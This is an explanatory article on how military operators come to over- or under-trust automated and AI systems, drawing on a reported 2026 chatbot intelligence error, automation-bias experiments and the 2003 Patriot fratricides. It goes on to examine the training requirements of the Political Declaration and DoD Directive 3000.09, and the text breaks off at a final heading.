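# Operators misjudging military AI, and training as a remedy

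## How do military operators come to misjudge an AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort radar tracks, pick out possible targets, summarize intelligence and guide weapons. The people who run these systems or approve their output can misjudge what a system is able to do in a given situation. They may then act on a false output or dismiss a true one. An operator is, strictly, the person who runs a military system, but the word can also cover the analyst or commander who relies on its output. The problem is older than current AI. In 2003, crews of the highly automated Patriot air defense system shot down friendly aircraft. Training is one of the main remedies governments have proposed, in the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09.

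In the spring of 2026, an error of this kind nearly caused an armed boarding at sea. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. According to that report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

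According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Commanders took the report as accurate and began preparing to stop the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

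Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quoted CNN's account of the preparations. Two sources described armed personnel getting ready to board, and two described military planes already in the air. Officials examined the report closely only just before the planned operation. They discovered that the analyst had written it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off.

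This account comes from four people whom CNN did not name. One of them called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war." Schuler noted that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. One unconfirmed episode cannot show how common such errors are, but according to The Maritime Executive's summary, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that no joint guidelines exist for catching them.

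If the account is right, there were two different misjudgments. The analyst accepted a wrong answer from a chatbot. The commanders never dealt with the chatbot. They received a document in a familiar format, which gave them no prompt to ask how its central claim had been produced. The second use of AI seems harmless, but it hid the first. The error was finally caught by going back to the underlying intelligence, which happened very late.

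### Over-trust, under-trust and automation bias

The chatbot was a decision-support system, which is software that informs or recommends a decision but does not apply force. Operators over-trust such a system, or a weapon, when they rely on it more than its performance in the situation warrants, and under-trust it when they rely on it less than that. Because the warranted level of reliance depends on the situation, an operator can go from one to the other when circumstances change, even if their attitude stays the same.

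Operators can rely on automation too much or too little, and researchers who study how people work with machines have long treated these errors as a pair. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse", which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions, and under-reliance "disuse". McCarley, in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, described disuse as a common response to aids that are not perfectly accurate, with people disregarding the advice even when it might help them. In air defense that could mean ignoring a correct warning of an incoming missile. In a July 2026 essay in *Future Tech*, a section of the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC) website, John Babick wrote that a destroyer's second-in-command needs sailors to trust onboard AI enough to use it, but not so much that they stop thinking for themselves.

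Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, stressed that it can persist in the face of contradictory information, and that it erodes a user's ability to control an AI system in any meaningful way. The bias produces two kinds of error:

- An **error of commission** happens when a person follows wrong advice from the system. The analyst's acceptance of the false cargo identification was one.
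- An **error of omission** happens when a person misses something because the system did not flag it. A radar operator commits one by overlooking a hostile aircraft that the software failed to highlight.

Omission is the harder of the two to catch in the act, since there is no bad recommendation for a colleague to question.

### An experiment with a fallible aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments on both errors in 1999. Skitka described the set-up in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered, and had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended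 the response, while the other half had only the map and the gauges.

The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could miss events or give faulty advice, and that the map and gauges were always accurate. They then had the aid give no prompt for six events and a wrong prompt for six others. A student who checked the map and gauges would have got all twelve right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or about 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or about 3%. The aid also gave six wrong prompts, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or about 65%, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student resisted every wrong prompt, and 23% followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gave the same three error rates in its summary of the published paper.

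The students underestimated the aid, yet they still made errors by following it. On average, they estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Skitka found that students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. Telling operators a system's error rate may therefore not fix the problem, because people can be cautious in their beliefs about a machine and still rely on it to do the checking.

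Professional pilots behaved in much the same way. In simulated flights described by Aviation Today, a cockpit alert falsely indicated an engine fire. Before the flight, the pilots had been reminded of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, and afterwards they wrote on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

A second person may not help either. In a follow-up, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews and found no difference in either type of error.

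The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it, but their remaining mistakes were concentrated in the cases where the aid failed. Whether the aid is worth having therefore depends on how serious mistakes in those cases are. In the experiment a wrong button press had no consequences, and the participants were students earning course credit, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to a missile crew. The pilots' behavior suggests that the effect would still run in the same direction.

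### Supervisory control and the cost of watching

Unlike the students, who were busy throughout, many military operators have too little to do. In supervisory control, a person monitors an automated process and intervenes when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, reviewed research on such work for the US Army Research Laboratory, with air defense in mind. Their running example was the Patriot, whose operator can hand part of the engagement to the computer by switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode, and can take it back.

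A ten-step scale from the engineer Thomas Sheridan shows how much can lie between manual and automatic. At the fifth step, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. At the sixth, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. The two steps sound alike and both keep a human involved, but if the operator is inattentive, the action goes ahead only at step six.

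Operators can be expected to become inattentive. Hawley and colleagues, citing earlier studies, reported that even highly motivated people struggle to keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little is happening. Designers have tried to counter this by making operators keep a log, but operators can fill in a log without taking in what the entries mean. Inattentive operators lose situational awareness, which is the ability to perceive what is there, understand what it means and project what it will do next. They then notice abnormal events later and take longer to step in.

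Heavy workload is also a risk. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, reports that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. An air defense crew can face both light and heavy workloads in a single shift, with hours of empty sky followed by several tracks at once.

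Skill erodes more slowly. To judge whether an automated system is behaving correctly, an operator has to know what correct behavior is, and people mostly learn that by doing the job themselves. Automation takes away that practice. Hawley and colleagues quoted the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's worry that automated systems may be "riding on the skills" of former manual operators, whose successors will never have acquired them. Simulator sessions help maintain skills, but instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody knows about.

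After a long run of correct outputs, an operator may decide that further checks are pointless. Hawley and colleagues cited experimental results in which failures did more harm when the automation was more reliable. Repeated failures lower trust, which recovers slowly until operators understand the pattern of faults and learn to work around it. In both cases, operators base their reliance on recent experience, which may be a poor guide to the next engagement.

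The 2005 review drew mainly on aviation, process control and laboratory work, so it explains why air defense crews should be vulnerable but doesn't measure how often they err. Hawley and colleagues did not argue for going back to manual control, because they thought incoming threats had become too fast and the work too complex. Later experiments also found benefits from automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids for a supervisory control task with manual control, and found that performance improved with the aids on both the main task and a secondary one.

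### Why a correct figure can mislead

An attentive, skilled operator who knows a system's test results well can still misjudge it. For example, a hypothetical classifier labels radar tracks as hostile or friendly. It catches 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 5% of friendly ones, and these rates never change.

Suppose engineers test a classifier on a range where half of the tracks are hostile. Out of 10,000 tracks, it flags 4,750 of the 5,000 hostile ones and 250 of the 5,000 friendly ones, so 95% of its 5,000 alarms are right. The unit then deploys to a region with heavy civilian and allied traffic, where 1 track in 100 is hostile. Out of 10,000 tracks there, the classifier flags 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 495 of the 9,900 friendly ones, so about 16% of its 590 alarms are right.

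| Hostile tracks per 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |

In general, if *p* is the proportion of tracks that are hostile, the share of alarms that are right is 0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). This share depends on the classifier's quality, which the two fixed rates measure, and on *p*, which depends on what is flying.

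An operator who applies the 95% figure from the test range in the field will trust the alarms far too much, because five out of six will be for friendly aircraft. The absence of an alarm is more reliable in the field, where roughly 1 unflagged track in 1,900 is hostile, compared with 1 in 20 on the range. The operator should therefore trust the alarms less and the absence of an alarm more.

Operators can also trust a system too little. After months in which most alarms were false, a crew may learn to discount them. If a mass attack then raises the hostile share of contacts to one half, 95% of the alarms will be correct, but a crew with this habit will still discount them when doing so is most dangerous.

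### Other sources of misjudgment

The example held the classifier's two error rates fixed, but in real deployments they change. New aircraft types, decoys, jamming or bad weather can make a system less accurate while its display looks the same. Hawley and colleagues warned that the first users of an automated system should expect a "debugging period" in which they find out what it can and cannot do, because developers often fail to foresee the problems it will create. A software update can restart that period, because it may remove a fault that operators had learned to work around and introduce a new one. Their experience is then with a version that is no longer in use.

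Confident presentation also makes an AI system harder to judge, and chatbots are very good at it. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes two recent findings about civilian users. Researchers at Wharton found that people who use large language models spend less and less time scrutinizing the results, and rely on the AI's judgment even when they know it is wrong, a pattern they called "cognitive surrender." A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's default manner raised users' confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. Neither finding comes from soldiers or intelligence analysts. Still, a fluent paragraph about a ship's cargo invites less checking than a gauge in the red, because the paragraph already includes reasons to believe it.

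Time pressure can also lead operators to misjudge a system. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports that in the Iran war, AI tools sifted data far faster than any human could and flagged potential targets for commanders. Military Times cited a Washington Post account in which software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, helping US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that period, or about one every 86 seconds. This figure gives an idea of the pace at which people had to check targets, but it doesn't show how long each check took, because many teams work in parallel and planners prepare some targets well in advance.

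Over-trust in an AI system remains unproven as a cause of the US missile strike that hit an Iranian elementary school during the campaign and killed more than 150 people, though many critics blamed AI. Military Times relayed a CNN account, from sources briefed on preliminary findings, that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and people familiar with the campaign said the fault was human. On this evidence, the strike resulted from stale data that nobody corrected in time.

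## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles from the ground. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The military calls the mistaken killing of one's own or allied forces fratricide. In both cases, the system's software produced a false missile track and people acted on it. The crew that fired on the Tornado had almost no other information. In the F/A-18 case, an officer apparently triggered the launch while trying only to prepare the launchers.

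### What Patriot does and who controls it

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted cabin in which two soldiers run the engagement. Riggs (2004), a CBS 11 News reporter who traveled with a Patriot unit, described their work in *Blue On Blue*. The tactical control assistant uses a joystick to select a target on the radar screen and begins identifying it. The tactical control officer makes the decision. Several batteries report to a battalion command center, where a tactical director coordinates them. Permission to fire normally comes from an Air Force authority higher up, but in 2003 a crew could fire without it in self-defense.

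In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes match the fifth and sixth steps on Sheridan's scale. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. He thought the mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which works at lower altitudes, where traffic is denser and harder to identify.

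When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The Army came out of that war confident in the mode, and Hawley considered that confidence unwarranted.

The Patriot of 2003 used rule-based automation, not machine learning. Programmers wrote down the characteristics of each kind of threat, and the computer compared every track with those criteria. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* nevertheless attributes the F/A-18 loss to an "AI system deployed by US Navy", although the batteries belonged to the Army. After a failure, engineers can read a written rule and narrow it, but they have no equivalent rule to edit in a machine-learning classifier, which learns its criteria from examples.

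With either technology, a crew sees a finished label on a screen, has little time to accept or reject it, and may not know when it is unreliable. Hawley called Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and he expected newer automated systems to have the same weakness. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, added that military AI will also reach its users as software, through much the same procurement process.

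### The Tornado

In the early hours of March 23, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF inquiry into the shooting down of the second. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The programmers had made these criteria very broad to cover the many such missiles in use worldwide. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

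The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They checked the track with the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. They got no answer and fired. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

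Coalition forces were using two kinds of IFF signal:

- **Mode 4** is encrypted. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The inquiry thought a power failure in the aircraft's IFF system was the most likely reason, and discovered that the cockpit might not display a warning of such a failure. It ruled out the possibility that the navigator had switched the system off.
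- **Mode 1** is unencrypted, and all coalition aircraft in Iraq used it. The battery had not loaded the codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although an IFF system without power could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The battery was also operating "autonomously", which here means cut off from other units and has nothing to do with AI. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that with it they would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, pointed out that this left the battery dependent on a single source of identification, Mode 4, which failed.

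The crew themselves decided to fire. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that they had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry put it at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gave less than 10 seconds. The British figure is probably more reliable, since the inquiry had witness statements from both countries and Hawley mentioned his figure only in passing, though the two may measure different intervals. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track once the aircraft's path changed. But the crew believed a missile was heading for their own radar, so waiting would have seemed very dangerous.

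### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On March 24 another Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery, damaging its radar without hurting anyone, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. This American missile was the only anti-radiation missile in any of the three incidents. Lock-ons had become a familiar danger by then. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes a history of the air war in which crews took evasive action and radioed control aircraft to get Patriot batteries to break their lock.

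Ding explained that when several Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile track. Riggs saw such tracks in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into the operations center shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and they told him afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army document that Riggs quoted shows that a unit in Jordan had already had the same problem, but that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

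According to Hawley (2017), commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by having batteries put their launchers on standby. This left the system in automatic mode but unable to fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The change was meant to give people a second look at each track.

Just after midnight on April 2, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back from a mission near Karbala. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) outlines Central Command's findings. One battery mistook White's F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command center, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, made the same error and decided that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made all three groups "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But if interference between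 the radars had produced the track, the reports were not independent and should have added little confidence.

The sources disagree about what happened next. According to The Washington Post, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley says the tactical director said, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order removed the only thing preventing the system from firing. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Hawley's version is more convincing because Riggs's sources had already given much the same account in 2004. Central Command's summary may describe the order's effect rather than its wording.

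In Hawley's account, the interceptor was launched at a ballistic missile that did not exist, flew towards it, then switched on its own seeker and detected White's F/A-18 instead. This is hard to confirm because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight. Central Command said in December 2004 that it would take no disciplinary action, although its investigators had found violations of standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

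### How common were these errors?

Hawley's 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory gives a fratricide rate of 18%. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Ding also counted the F-16 lock-on and got three out of 12, or 25%. With so few engagements, one more or fewer changes the percentage a lot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the nine missiles with the about 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew in 30 days. It gave the ratio of friendly flights to missiles as 4,000 to 1. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriot units let six other Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were going to land. Including those missiles would make the ratio somewhat lower.

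Patriot batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, so the risk to a pilot on any one sortie was low. Those same two losses made up 18% of Patriot engagements. The two rates differ so much because nearly everything in the sky was friendly, as in the earlier example of the hypothetical classifier. The board pointed out that about 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures were likely to happen.

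Patriot did well at its main job of stopping enemy missiles. The board judged eight of its nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of those missiles did any damage. Any change that made crews slower to fire therefore had to be weighed against the risk of missing enemy missiles.

### What the investigators found

The Defense Science Board named three main shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF (identification friend or foe) had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Air defense systems also shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board called for more operator involvement and control.

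The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors and did not rank them. Besides the classification criteria, the two IFF problems and the battery's isolation, it cited the rules of engagement, which were not robust enough to protect a misclassified aircraft. It also cited airspace planning, because the Tornado might have taken a different route if the planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were. It found the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF misleading. The remaining factor was firing doctrine and training. The crew were fully trained, but they had practiced recognizing generic threats, not false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq.

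The Army laboratory team led by Hawley gave "undisciplined automation" as its first explanation, meaning that designers automate functions, and users adopt them, without enough regard for the effect on human performance. Operators are then expected to handle whatever the machine cannot. Nobody had worked out what those tasks were for Patriot or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but the developers never fully corrected the problem and operator training did not cover it.

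According to Hawley, units also put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them with what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills". The board considered Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

In October 2004 the laboratory team made two recommendations:

1. The Army should re-examine how it automated air defense, and what it asked operators to do, so that soldiers and not the system would make the final decision to fire.
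2. It should develop more effective crews and command teams, and re-examine the level of expertise needed to operate Patriot on a modern battlefield.

The team deliberately chose the word "expertise" over "training" in the second recommendation, as Hawley explained in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). They meant the ability to think critically about a developing situation, using broad technical and tactical knowledge. Developing this ability takes suitable experience, mentoring and above all time, so the Army could not meet the recommendation by adding more drills.

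### How much does automation bias explain?

The laboratory team's other main explanation was automation bias. Its evidence was indirect and came from reading inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching training. Hawley wrote that the team's model was not meant as a step-by-step account of what operators did. Michael Vane, the general who commissioned the study, had also complained of "absolute trust in automation" at the outset. The team may well be right about the culture of Patriot units, but its evidence does not establish how particular operators reached their decisions.

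If automation bias explains the shootdowns as it explained the errors in Skitka's experiment, we would expect the Patriot operators to have had better information available and followed the machine anyway.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little evidence that the system was wrong. The software indicated a missile, the IFF check seemed to confirm this, and the crew had no data link that might have contradicted it. They had certainly learned to trust the system, and a more skeptical crew might have waited long enough for the track to change. But the inquiry found that a Mode 4 IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement, whatever the crew's attitude. Tighter classification criteria would probably have prevented them too. Automation bias therefore describes the doctrine the crew had been taught better than it describes a lapse on their part.

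Riggs reported that, with the F/A-18, pressing a tab would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check. By then, people at two batteries and the command center had accepted the false track, and automation bias is a plausible part of the reason. But it does not explain the launch. Commanders had put the launchers on standby because they no longer trusted the system to fire on its own, and a tactical director who shared that distrust could still have ordered them brought to ready. The immediate error was misunderstanding what the system would do next, and a poor workaround made that easier. The Army later replaced the workaround with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement.

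Ding doubted that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they would have had very little time and information to override the system. He traced the accidents to how the Army bought Patriot, in which operators tested the software only when it was too late to change the basic design. His account seems largely right for the Tornado.

The events around the F/A-18 are harder to reconcile with it. According to Riggs's unnamed Army sources, a battery about 100 miles further south saw White's lead aircraft change to a missile on its screen that same night. It had orders to launch, but its officers held fire until they had examined the flight data, and the aircraft survived. A day later, the battery involved in White's death saw 15 missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command center and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted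 the tracks and did not fire. The first battery had more time because it was further from the front, and the second had just learned from White's death that the display could be wrong.

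## What training do the Political Declaration and Directive 3000.09 require?

One of the Patriot crews that held fire had learned from Nathan White's death that its display could be wrong. Governments would rather teach operators such things in advance, and two policy documents from 2023 commit them to doing so. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is an international statement that the United States launched and other governments may endorse. Directive 3000.09 is an internal US Department of Defense order. The Declaration covers many more kinds of AI, but only the Directive gives named officials binding duties.

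### Measure G of the Declaration

Under measure G, one of ten in the Declaration, states should train "personnel who use or approve the use of military AI capabilities" so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". This understanding should help them make "appropriate context-informed judgments" on the use of the systems and reduce the risk of automation bias.

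Measure G therefore covers whoever approves a system's use as well as whoever operates it. The text does not define approval, which could mean a commander's decision to use a targeting tool in one operation or an official's decision to clear it for a whole force. In the Chinese ship incident, measure G clearly covered the analyst, who used a chatbot. But under either reading of approval, a state could comply fully without training the commanders who prepared the boarding, because they did not use the chatbot and apparently did not know that anyone had.

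People must understand "those systems", meaning the particular ones they use or approve, so a general course on machine learning would not be enough. How much understanding is sufficient depends on the decision they have to make. Someone who approves a radar classifier for a new region needs to know that an alarm is less likely to be right where most traffic is friendly. Someone who summarizes documents with a chatbot needs to know that a fluent summary can still misstate a ship's cargo.

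The Declaration does not define "context-informed judgment" either, but the phrase plainly means deciding how to use a system based on the particular circumstances. Test results alone are not enough for such a judgment. A radar operator, for example, must also consider what is flying that day. This may give the operator reason to trust the system more, so this part of measure G covers under-trust as well as over-trust.

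Measure G's clause on automation bias deals only with over-trust, and it assumes that understanding a system reduces that bias. But the students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid could be wrong, and most of them still followed it. If people can understand a system's limits and defer to it anyway, a state could give its personnel the understanding that measure G calls for without reducing their automation bias.

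The State Department released a first version of the Declaration in February 2023. Its training measure covered the same people and called for context-informed judgments, but it did not mention automation bias. The November version added automation bias to that measure and removed the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the measure on appropriate care. The final text therefore sets a higher standard for training but is less specific about how much judgment people must exercise.

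The Declaration is not legally binding. Endorsing states pledge to implement its measures, make that commitment public and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. It sets no syllabus, minimum hours, test or inspection, so each state decides what counts as sufficient understanding. The State Department listed 58 endorsing states as of late November 2024. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security does not mention the Declaration, so it is unclear how much weight the current US administration gives it.

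### The Directive from 2012 to 2023

The Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012. It applies to autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and to semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

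The department has never defined "appropriate" in the Directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. Setting a single level would be hard for weapons as different as a homing missile and a base's air defenses. But without a definition, the services must train operators to exercise a degree of judgment that nobody has specified.

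Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the current version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change". That is accurate for training, since the main duties are almost word for word those in the 2012 version. Human Rights Watch noticed that "shall" had become "will" throughout, which might look like a weakening, but a Pentagon official told a civil society briefing that the change only followed the department's style guide.

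### What the Directive requires

Four paragraphs of the 2023 Directive matter most for how well operators understand their weapons.

| Paragraph | Who is responsible | What they must do | Which weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9.b.(7) | The services, Special Operations Command and defense agencies | Certify that operators have had training | All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| 2.9.b.(8) | The same bodies | Set up and periodically review training, so that operators and commanders understand the system | All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
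| 4.1.d.(4) | Three senior Pentagon officials | Verify before fielding that adequate training exists and that people use it | Only weapons that need senior review |
| 1.2.a.(3) | No official named; paragraph 2.9.b.(6) gives the task to the services and agencies | Provide an interface that trained operators can readily understand | All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |

**Certification.** Under paragraph 2.9.b.(7), operators must be certified as trained in the system's capabilities, the doctrine for its use, and its tactics, techniques and procedures. This is the only certificate of training in the Directive. The glossary defines operators as people who operate a platform or weapon system, so a commander who only orders the weapon's use does not need one. The certificate shows that operators were trained, but not that the training worked. The British inquiry described the crew that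 shot down the Tornado as fully trained, so the Army could presumably have certified them.

Paragraph 2.9.b.(8) comes closer to requiring what that crew lacked. Operators and commanders must understand how a system's autonomy works, and what it can and cannot do, "under realistic operational conditions" that include an adversary's possible actions. The crew's practice against generic threats would hardly have met this standard. Of the four paragraphs, this one most resembles measure G.

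The Directive's training requirement is weak on timing, because the services must review training "periodically", with no set interval and no event that would force an early review. For testing, by contrast, paragraph 2.9.b.(3) requires the services to watch for changes in a system's design or surroundings that call for more tests. If a unit moves from a test range to crowded airspace, that duty may lead to new testing, but the operators can keep relying on their old training until the next review.

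Before the weapon is fielded, three officials from outside the service that wants it must verify that adequate training is available, periodically reviewed and "used by system operators and commanders" (paragraph 4.1.d.(4)). They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Under paragraph 4.1.d.(1), they must also verify that training, interfaces and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. This is the closest the Directive comes to requiring a test of results, but it sets no method or pass mark.

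**Interfaces.** Training cannot make up for a display that doesn't show what the machine is about to do. The 2012 version already required interfaces that trained operators could readily understand. In 2023 the department added an example to paragraph 1.2.a.(3) of an interface that clearly indicates which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown seems to have needed that information.

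The Directive does not mention automation bias, but its definition of failure includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction", so the general duty to minimize failures covers over-trust. A service could still comply with every training paragraph without teaching operators how people come to defer to machines. Measure G of the Political Declaration, by contrast, explicitly calls for training to reduce the risk of automation bias.

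### Which systems fall outside the Directive's rules?

The Directive's largest exclusion, in paragraph 1.1.b.(7), is for systems that are not weapon systems. The Directive therefore does not cover an analyst's chatbot, however serious the action that follows from its output. It does cover software that cues or prioritizes targets when that software is part of a semi-autonomous weapon system. It is much less clear whether it covers a separate program that sends a list of coordinates to a headquarters. The Declaration has no such boundary, and its definition of AI includes generating recommendations and performing tasks that "remain purely in the digital realm".

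The Directive covers other systems but exempts them from the senior review. Paragraph 1.2.d.(2), for example, exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons, meaning those whose operators can step in and stop an engagement. To qualify, the weapons must be defending an installation or a crewed platform against an attack that is time-critical or large enough to overwhelm the defenses, and their targets must be materiel, which roughly means equipment and not people.

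Patriot fits most of this description, though the Directive does not name it. Its automatic mode makes it both autonomous and operator-supervised, and a weapon that also has a semi-automatic mode still counts as autonomous. A Patriot battery guarding an air base against ballistic missiles seems to meet every condition.

The argument is weaker for a battery that moves forward with ground troops, since it may have no installation to defend. Crewed aircraft are also a difficult case, because they are equipment with people inside and neither version of the Directive settles whether that matters. Patriot would probably be exempt in its main role but might not be in others. In practice, the question would arise only for a modified version, because the review takes place before development and fielding, and Patriot has long been in service.

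Whether or not Patriot is exempt, the Army would still have to certify its operators and review their training, because those duties apply to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The exemption removes the verification by the three senior officials. This is awkward, because Patriot is among the best-documented cases of operators misjudging an automated weapon. The exemption exists because these systems protect people from attacks that leave no time for manual control, and slow approval would leave those people exposed.

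The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the senior review, including its verification of training, in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not extend to paragraph 2.9.b, so the duty to train and certify operators remains. But in urgent cases crews will probably have little time to learn a new weapon, which is when an outside check of their training would be most useful.

The senior review may have examined few weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quoted a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The department has disclosed little since, so for most weapons, each service probably checks its own compliance with the training rules.

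### The revision ordered in 2026

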